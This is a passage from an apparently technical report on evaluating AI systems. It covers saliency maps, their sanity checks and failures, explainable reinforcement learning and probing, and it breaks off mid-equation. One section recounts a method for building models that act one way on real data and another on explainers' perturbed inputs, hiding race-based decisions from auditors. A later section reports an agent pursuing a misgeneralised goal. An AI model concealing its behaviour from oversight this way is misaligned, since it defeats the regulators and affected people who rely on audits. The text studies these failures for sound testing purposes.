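NVIDIA's engineers built PilotNet, their end-to-end steering network, without human-readable interfaces between its stages. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that they did so because hand-designed interfaces can fail to pass on information that later stages need. Attribution is one of the few remaining ways to examine such a network.

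In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) investigated what information their neural network, PilotNet, used to steer. They had trained it on single images from a front-facing camera, each paired with a human driver's steering command. Five convolutional layers process the image, and three further layers turn the result into a steering command, expressed as one divided by the turning radius.

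Their method finds where the convolutional layers are most active. It averages the activity within each layer, enlarges the average from the top layer to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the result down to the input image. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings and the lower parts of cars. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass verge. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal line belonging to a crosswalk. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in the training data. Tate, who used this work as his example of instrumenting cognition, observed that PilotNet barely responds to the road surface and responds mainly to features that indicate where the road isn't.

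These maps are convincing, and Bojarski and colleagues tested whether they were faithful. They divided each image into the highlighted regions, which they widened by 30 pixels, and the background. Then they shifted one part sideways and fed the altered image to PilotNet. Over a sample of 200 images, they plotted the median change in the steering command against the size of the shift. When they moved the highlighted regions, the command changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they moved the entire image. Moving only the background changed the command much less.

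The shifting experiment is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. An intervention was more necessary for PilotNet than for most networks because its map uses only activity in the convolutional layers and ignores the three layers that produce the steering command. Replacing the weights of those three layers with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the map unchanged. The shifting experiment is therefore the only evidence linking the map to the steering.

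Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. If they covered most of it, moving them would be nearly the same as moving the whole image. Shifting randomly chosen regions of the same area would have shown whether the effect came from the choice of regions or only from their size. The experiment also moved all the highlighted regions together, so it doesn't establish that any particular one, such as the construction vehicle, affected the steering.

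### A horse classifier that relied on a caption

Bojarski and colleagues found roughly what they hoped for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to find classifiers that relied on the wrong cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he couldn't answer when he couldn't see the face. Researchers have named learned models' use of shortcuts after him.

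Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers did very well on the horse pictures. LRP maps showed that the network's score came from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's came largely from the lower left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing it.

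Accuracy on the test pictures couldn't have revealed this, because those pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

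Nobody can look through ten thousand heat maps, so the team also built a tool called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, and a person then looks at a few groups. For horses it found four groups of maps, centred on

- a horse and rider,
- a source tag in an upright picture,
- a source tag in a wide picture,
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

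The tool also showed, unexpectedly, that the deep network had learned to use the padding around images as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the borders of the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The team had missed the network's use of padding when they inspected maps by hand for all twenty classes. Changing how the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

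Both cases are successes, and the padding case is the better one because nobody suspected padding beforehand. In each case, researchers formed a suspicion from the map and proved it by altering the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that play video games, where the maps have to account for choices made over time.

### Maps that stay the same when the network changes

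*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that several popular methods failed. Both are based on the idea that a map which explains what a network has learned must change when that learning is gone.

In the parameter test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has not learned what distinguishes a dog from a shoe, so it does no better than chance on new pictures. They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps rank the pixels by importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are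 unrelated.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since randomising the network's layers changed their maps substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed. It sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures, but its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. So did those of a hybrid with Grad-CAM. The maps from both methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the network or its training data.

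Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers was enough to scramble the signs of the scores and reduce the rank correlation to about zero. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the scores, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the object's shape remains visible even if the gradients are meaningless. An analyst who judged by eye could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a sound explanation.

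A method that fails the parameter test is unsuitable for debugging, because its maps would look the same if the network had learned something quite different. Passing the test is much less informative, since a method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would also pass.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the verdict on guided backpropagation. It argues that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task, and instead uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. A network trained on the shape and another trained on the digit beside it should then produce different maps for the same picture, and the tester knows which object each map should highlight. On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps that differed from those of a random network. The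 objection seems fair, because an edge detector and a faithful map will both show a bird if the picture contains nothing else. But the new results support guided backpropagation only for identifying which object mattered. In the original experiments, its maps still failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

The tests have since become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them from classifiers to detectors, which also locate objects and are closer to what a vehicle uses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to produce its own heat maps. It still relies on the parameter test, and reports that the heat maps have low similarity to the originals once the weights are random.

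### Shortcuts that the tester doesn't know about

Whoever certifies a vehicle is unlikely to know in advance which shortcuts it uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested attribution under these conditions by planting shortcuts in the training data. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands from which a network estimates bone age. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class.

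To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, they then added the signal to pictures of other classes and counted how often each network switched to the class that went with it. A network that switched more than 85 per cent of the time was classed as relying on the shortcut. The sound networks used for comparison had to switch less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

They compared heat maps with an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. These are some of the results for the tag.

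| Comparison | Bone age, gradient | Bone age, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged picture: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Sound network, tagged picture: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Untagged picture: map of the relying network against map of the sound one | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

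When the tester shows a network a tagged picture, the map highlights the tag (top row), whether or not the network relies on it. On the dog pictures, the sound network's gradient map matched the tag slightly better than the map of the network that relied on the tag. A tester who rejected networks whose maps highlighted the tag would therefore have rejected a sound one. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this error by cutting the tag out to see what happened.

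The bottom row covers the case where the tester has no tagged pictures because she doesn't know that tags matter. No map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the problem in this case. Their results firmly support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the bone-age networks. The gradient maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37, but the tester could use that difference only if she had a sound network for comparison. If she knew she had one, she would have little reason to examine the other.

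The methods struggled to reveal the blurred background even when the tester knew what to look for. Blur is spread over a large area, so there is no specific spot for a heat map to highlight. Heat maps also did poorly in a blinded experiment in which 200 people used the explanations to judge a dog classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the pessimistic result with another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective after all. The padding that SpRAy found also seems to contradict that result. The findings differ because Lapuschkin and colleagues analyzed a large collection of images in which the tags and the padding were present, so the maps could highlight them. The practical lesson for testers is to compute maps for all the training data and sort them, rather than inspect a few clean examples. This can catch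 a shortcut that is visible and fairly common, but it won't help with blur.

### Models built to mislead

None of the networks discussed so far was designed to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a developer who wants to hide what a model does from a regulator. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which tend to look different from real data. The developer can therefore build a model that behaves one way on real data and another way on the altered inputs.

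Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. Their models decided real cases purely by race or sex. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify race or sex as important in any test case.

A military vendor may have no such intention, but defence buyers must consider concealed faults, and a tester who can only query a system is most exposed to this trick. Gradients of the real network at real inputs don't depend on altered copies of the input, which is one argument for getting access to the network's internals. A milder form of the same problem occurs in models that weren't built to deceive. A stop sign with its shape removed is a red smear unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the tester may learn little from the smear's score about how the detector treats real signs.

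### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The failures described so far are specific to particular methods. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that testers can't reliably use a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, to answer their most common questions.

The family consists of methods that are complete (they have the adding-up property) and linear. Linearity means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

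A tester wants to use the score of feature j to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when that feature varies within a distance δ of its present value. For example, the output might stay constant or it might change. Let specificity be the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any rule based on the attribution alone,

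specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without looking at the model.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the interval the tester is asking about. A black image or a set of training data nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.

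An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Three detectors each give a score of 0.1 to a sign with no redness and 0.9 to a sign with a redness of 0.8. Completeness requires any method in the family to give redness an attribution of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for all three detectors. The paint on the second sign then fades to a redness of 0.7.

- Detector A's score rises steadily with redness, so it falls to 0.8.
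- Detector B's score reaches 0.9 at a redness of 0.3 and stays there, so nothing changes.
- Detector C's score peaks at 1.0 when redness is 0.6 and declines after that, so it goes up to 0.95.

With the same attribution, fading can cause a loss, no change or a gain. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

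This is a worst-case result, and training may not produce worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a proof and experiments. For a very simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better on images.

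The image result needs careful interpretation because each feature in those experiments was a single pixel, and testers want to know about whole objects such as signs and pedestrians. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test the methods on whole objects.

Researchers often suggest improving integrated gradients by choosing a better baseline. In these experiments, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero, but both were often close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues add that a user cannot know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

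The theorem's scope is limited. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change in a feature, the plain gradient perfectly measures the model's sensitivity. The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the attribution, so it does not apply if the tester runs the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose that the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, and that the tester looks for a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. If she tries n random values, she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real dependence with probability

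1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs detect the dependence 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features the tester has to vary together. For ten pixels that form a watermark, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs, which fits a detection chance of about 0.4¹⁰ per run. A computer can easily do that many runs for one watermark but not for every group of pixels in an image, so the tester still needs a way to choose which groups to test.

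*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a more recent preprint with computer-checked proofs, states that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, complete and stable across retraining. If all the red objects in the training data are octagonal, one training run may produce a detector that relies mainly on colour, and another run may produce an equally accurate one that relies mainly on shape. A faithful ranking has to put colour first for one detector and shape first for the other, so it can't stay the same from run to run unless it leaves the two unranked, which makes it incomplete. The result is hardly surprising, but it matters for certifying systems that receive updates, because an attribution computed for one version may not hold for the next.

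### What a tester may infer from a map alone

For the vehicle that stops for anything red, a good heat map of a stop sign photograph would highlight the sign. It would do the same for a vehicle that recognises the sign by its shape and lettering, since the red pixels and the octagon are in the same place. A heat map shows where the evidence was, but the tester needs to know which property of that place the network used. The Shapley calculation exposed the shortcut because somebody had already thought of treating colour as a separate feature, and anyone who had thought of that could have tested the vehicle directly with a sign painted blue.

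A map is more useful when the shortcut lies elsewhere in the picture, as the source tags did. If the bright area falls on a caption, a border or a pole beside the sign, it gives the tester a specific hypothesis that she might otherwise have missed and can test within minutes. She can't conclude from the map alone that the network relies on the caption, because sound networks also produced maps that highlighted an irrelevant tag. She also can't rule out the dark areas, because pixels with zero attribution can still strongly affect the output. With a black baseline, zero attribution may only mean that the pixels were black.

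From an attribution map alone, a tester can infer which regions to alter first, but not whether they matter. To find out whether a region matters, she should remove or move it in many real images, measure the change in the output, and compare this with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere in the same images. She can draw a few firmer conclusions if she knows more than the map shows. If she knows that the model is linear, she can read its behaviour from the scores. If she has the true gradient of the network that will go into service, she can predict the network's response to very small changes in the image for which the gradient was computed.

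## Explaining agents that act over time

An attribution map explains one output for one input, but a robot or a game-playing program acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a survey drone turns away from its target. An attribution map of the camera image at that moment can't show that the drone is heading for a charging station, or that it will come back afterwards. The tester needs to know the drone's policy, which is the rule it uses to select an action in each situation, and the goal the policy serves.

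Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. Developers define a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Many of these agents also learn to estimate the expected return Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over everything that may happen. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of its value, so an agent may choose an action for the sake of a reward many steps later. A simple agent picks the action with the highest Q. Comparing Q values shows how strongly the agent favours one action over another, but doesn't explain why it does.

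### Splitting the expected return into parts

Reward decomposition breaks Q into parts that a person can name. Before training, developers sort the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. The agent learns a separate estimate Q_c for each type c and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The output is a set of bars for each action, one bar per type. A survey drone with a half-empty battery might produce these estimates:

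| Type of reward | Continue the survey | Return to base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey data | +12 | +3 | +9 |
| Loss of the drone | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Energy used | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total Q | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The drone continues because the extra data outweigh the extra risk. The tester can also see how close the decision was. If the true risk were twice the estimate for both actions, the totals would be −2 for continuing and 0 for turning back, so the drone should turn back.

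These bars are faithful in one respect, since the agent adds up exactly these numbers to choose its action. They don't explain why the network predicts a loss of 6 or show whether that prediction is correct. Developers also have to build the method into the agent before training. A tester could train separate estimates for a finished agent, but the agent wouldn't use them to choose its actions.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward bars help people understand an agent. They recruited 124 students with no training in AI and built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw heat maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw it along with their group's explanation,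 if any. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group, who saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw only one kind did not do significantly better than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

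The prediction results were much less encouraging, and no group became more accurate over the session. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, all four groups sometimes did no better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

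The most useful result for testers is that only participants who saw the reward bars noticed a bug in the agent. Its estimates often included a large penalty for damaging allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these estimates while exploring, when it sometimes attacked allies at random, and it kept them after the exploration stopped. The bug was hard to see in the agent's behaviour, because it appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the bug, and most of those who saw the bars missed it.

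### Picking the moments that matter

Reward bars explain one choice at a time, and a mission may contain thousands. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead summarise a policy with a few short clips of the moments when the choice matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the drone in the table has only those two options, the importance of its decision is 4 − 1 = 3. If it encounters a power line and estimates a return of 5 for climbing and −60 for flying straight, the importance is 5 − (−60) = 65, and the summary is far more likely to include that moment.

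The algorithm needs the policy, its Q-values and a simulator. In the experiments, it ran 50 simulations, calculated the importance of each state and kept the five most important moments, dropping the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states so viewers could see what led up to the agent's choice and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary to avoid near-identical clips.

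Amir and Amir tested this on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were about five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

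Clips from the start of play were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best player taking risks early and expected it to lose. Anyone who judges a machine by the first minutes of a demonstration could make the same mistake. Viewers' confidence also didn't reliably reflect their accuracy. For one pair, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their choice.

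The main weakness for T&E is that importance depends on the agent's own estimates. A drone that never learned that power lines are dangerous would assign about the same value to climbing as to flying straight on. The state's importance would then be close to zero, and the summary would leave out the moment the tester needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

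*I Don't Think So* (2021) identifies another limit. Two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the states both rate as important. The paper's method therefore looks for states in which their policies disagree. Testers could use the same idea to compare a machine's software before and after an update.

Newer work looks for more compact summaries. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one approach that lists landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises policies in text. Reward bars and clips may work best together. In the user studies in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), people understood an agent's preferences significantly better with both reward decomposition and a contrastive form of highlights than with either alone.

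### Replacing the network with a tree

Clips are only examples, and a certifier would like a guarantee that covers every state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, get closer to one by replacing the network with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, takes a trained network, its Q-values and a simulator, and works as follows:

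1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action costs more.
3. Run the tree in the simulator. Its mistakes will lead to states that the network never visited, so look up what the network would have done there and add this to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that performs best.

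The weight of a state is the network's estimated return from that state minus its estimated return for the worst action there. For a network that always picks the action with the highest Q, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The weighting keeps the trees small. To get a perfect score at the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

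Bastani and colleagues then checked trees with software that searches for counterexamples by logic instead of simulation. For a simplified Pong, in which the paddle only has to keep the ball in play, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in simulation, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle would oscillate and could miss the ball. The team added one node to correct this, then proved in less than five seconds that the new tree never loses from any of the starting states they considered. Simulation could not have given that assurance. The original network scored perfectly in fifty games, which only puts its failure rate below about 3/50, or 6 per cent.

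Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote that the counterexample did not work against the original network, so the fault had arisen when the network was copied into a tree. A tree that plays as well as a network may still act differently in some states, so a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. The certifier can rely on the proof only if the tree itself goes into service.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. The tree received the position and velocity of the ball and the position of the paddle, not an image. In the Tempe crash, the software misclassified the woman and mispredicted her path before it chose a response, and a proof about the choice alone would not have covered either error. Proofs of this kind need a model of how each action affects the world. The team had no such model for Atari Pong, so they checked only whether small changes in the state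 would change the tree's action.

A tree that software can check may still be too hard for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees are too deep for people to work through, even though explicit rules determine each action. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to come close to the network's score.

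### Why this and not that?

People who question a machine's decision often have an alternative in mind. If the machine uses a planner, which searches an explicit model of actions and their effects, software can answer by working out that alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that starts from the planning model, the plan and the user's question. The method turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the planner again, so the user can compare the two plans. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) lists common questions and the constraints that correspond to them.

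| Question | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | It must leave out A |
| Why is A not in the plan? | It must include A |
| Why A rather than B? | It must include B and leave out A |
| Why A before B? | B must come before A |
| Why is A outside a certain time window? | A must fall inside the window |

Suppose a drone plans to recharge before it inspects a bridge, and the operator asks why it doesn't inspect the bridge first. The planner can try again with the order reversed. It might return a plan that takes 12 minutes longer, or find that no plan works because the battery would run out over the river. The operator can then add another constraint and ask again. If the new plan is better than the original, the operator has found a weakness in the planner. But if the planner's model underestimates how fast the battery drains in wind, both plans will contain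 the same error.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends such a tool to hybrid domains, which combine discrete actions, such as taking off, with continuous changes, such as a draining battery. Planning for drones and vehicles usually involves both.

A learned policy may come without a planning model, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a hand-drawn graph of which variables each action affects and how these lead to reward. During training, software estimates the strength of each link from the agent's experience. To answer "why not action B?", it compares the causal chain of the action taken with that of B and reports the differences. For example, it explained that an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II built supply depots instead of barracks because it had one depot, the model called for three,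 and the agent needed more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings.

The method was tested on 120 people in four groups of 30. Participants watched five clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, and answering "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
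|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given causal explanations made significantly more correct predictions than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) or a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). They got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with about 4.2 for people given no explanation. People given the detailed version did not do significantly better than either of those two groups. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

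A gain in prediction is valuable, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the agent never uses the causal model. In a separate check, the model predicted the StarCraft agent's next action about 95 per cent of the time, but a simulated walking robot's only 57 per cent of the time. The goals in the explanations also come from the graph the researchers drew, so the method assumes the agent pursues the goal its designers intended.

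### Testing stories about game-playing agents

Researchers have also used heat maps to support claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

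Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims about agents playing Atari games, using versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score directly. These changes produced ordinary game screens, whereas blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the heat map highlighted the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter on the map in some positions and fainter in others, so the map depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. They did not measure where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still aim at tunnels, but the map is poor evidence that it does.

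In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Changing the displayed score affected the agent's performance, usually because it died early, so the map had correctly highlighted something the agent used. But the map stayed almost the same whether the change did much harm or little. The third claim was that enemies became brighter on the map as they approached the player. This had seemed true to people watching the game, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation, and moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

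Three case studies with one type of agent show that a plausible explanation can fail a simple test, and that very few of the published claims had been tested this way. The sample is too small and narrow to show how often such explanations are wrong.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

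They found a similar ambiguity in a maze where the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It had relied on colour, like the vehicle that stops for anything red, when its developers might have meant shape.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In a later replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But an agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region, so developers can't assume that a little variation will be enough.

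On the original training levels, most of the techniques described here would not have revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. CoinRun has only one source of reward, so a reward bar would have been labeled "coin" whatever the estimate depended on. Highlights would have shown the agent reaching the coin. An extracted tree might have used the coin's position, because on those levels it predicts the agent's actions as well as the end wall's position does. A causal graph drawn by the designers would have shown the coin as the goal. Langosco and colleagues did make heat maps, but these highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so either could have been the goal.

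An intervention on the agent's value estimate does reveal the problem. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin at different stages of a level. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A tester could run this check on still images, but she would first have to suspect that the coin might not always be at the end of the level. If she suspected this, she could also move the coin and watch the agent, or make highlights from levels with moved coins.

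Even the critic's value estimates did not reliably predict what the agent would do. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A tester who had inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. Any explanation that relies on value estimates carries the same risk if a separate part of the agent chooses the actions.

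## Reading and altering a network's internal representations

A tester can read an agent's value estimate because developers built the network to output it, but most of what a trained network computes has no label. An end-to-end driving network turns each camera image into thousands of activations, the output values of its individual units. These may contain information about a pedestrian at the kerb or a lane change the car is going to make. A tester has to find this information among the activations and then check whether it affects what the car does.

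### Probes and their controls

To build a probe that detects pedestrians from the driving network's activity, the tester runs the network on several thousand labelled images, records the activations g of one layer, and trains a linear classifier on the records. For each class k, here "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the probe computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

and picks the class with the higher score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w_k, so the driving network stays as it was. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new images.

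High accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the network. A probe with many parameters can learn to recognise pedestrians from activations that contain little more than the raw image. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were probing language models for parts of speech, and for the control task they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

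selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that gets 97 per cent of the real labels and 90 per cent of the random ones right has a selectivity of only 7 points, so it may have memorised most of its answers. A probe that scores 95 and 55 per cent is slightly less accurate but gives better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that, in predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

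*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn the random labels. In its experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially when a network with random weights replaced the trained one, so part of that accuracy had come from the trained network. The same could happen with a driving network if the tester gave every street its own random label. A network that represents streets precisely would make these labels easy to learn, and the resulting low selectivity would make a sound probe look unreliable.

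Random-label controls also miss some shortcuts that a probe can take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from a language model's internal states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. The success rate differs between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control for this was a probe trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tester probing a driving network for "about to turn" should likewise shuffle labels among images from the same stretch of road, in case the probe only detects the junction.

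### Information present and information used

Even a perfect, highly selective probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute the steering command as

s = 3h₁ + 0h₂

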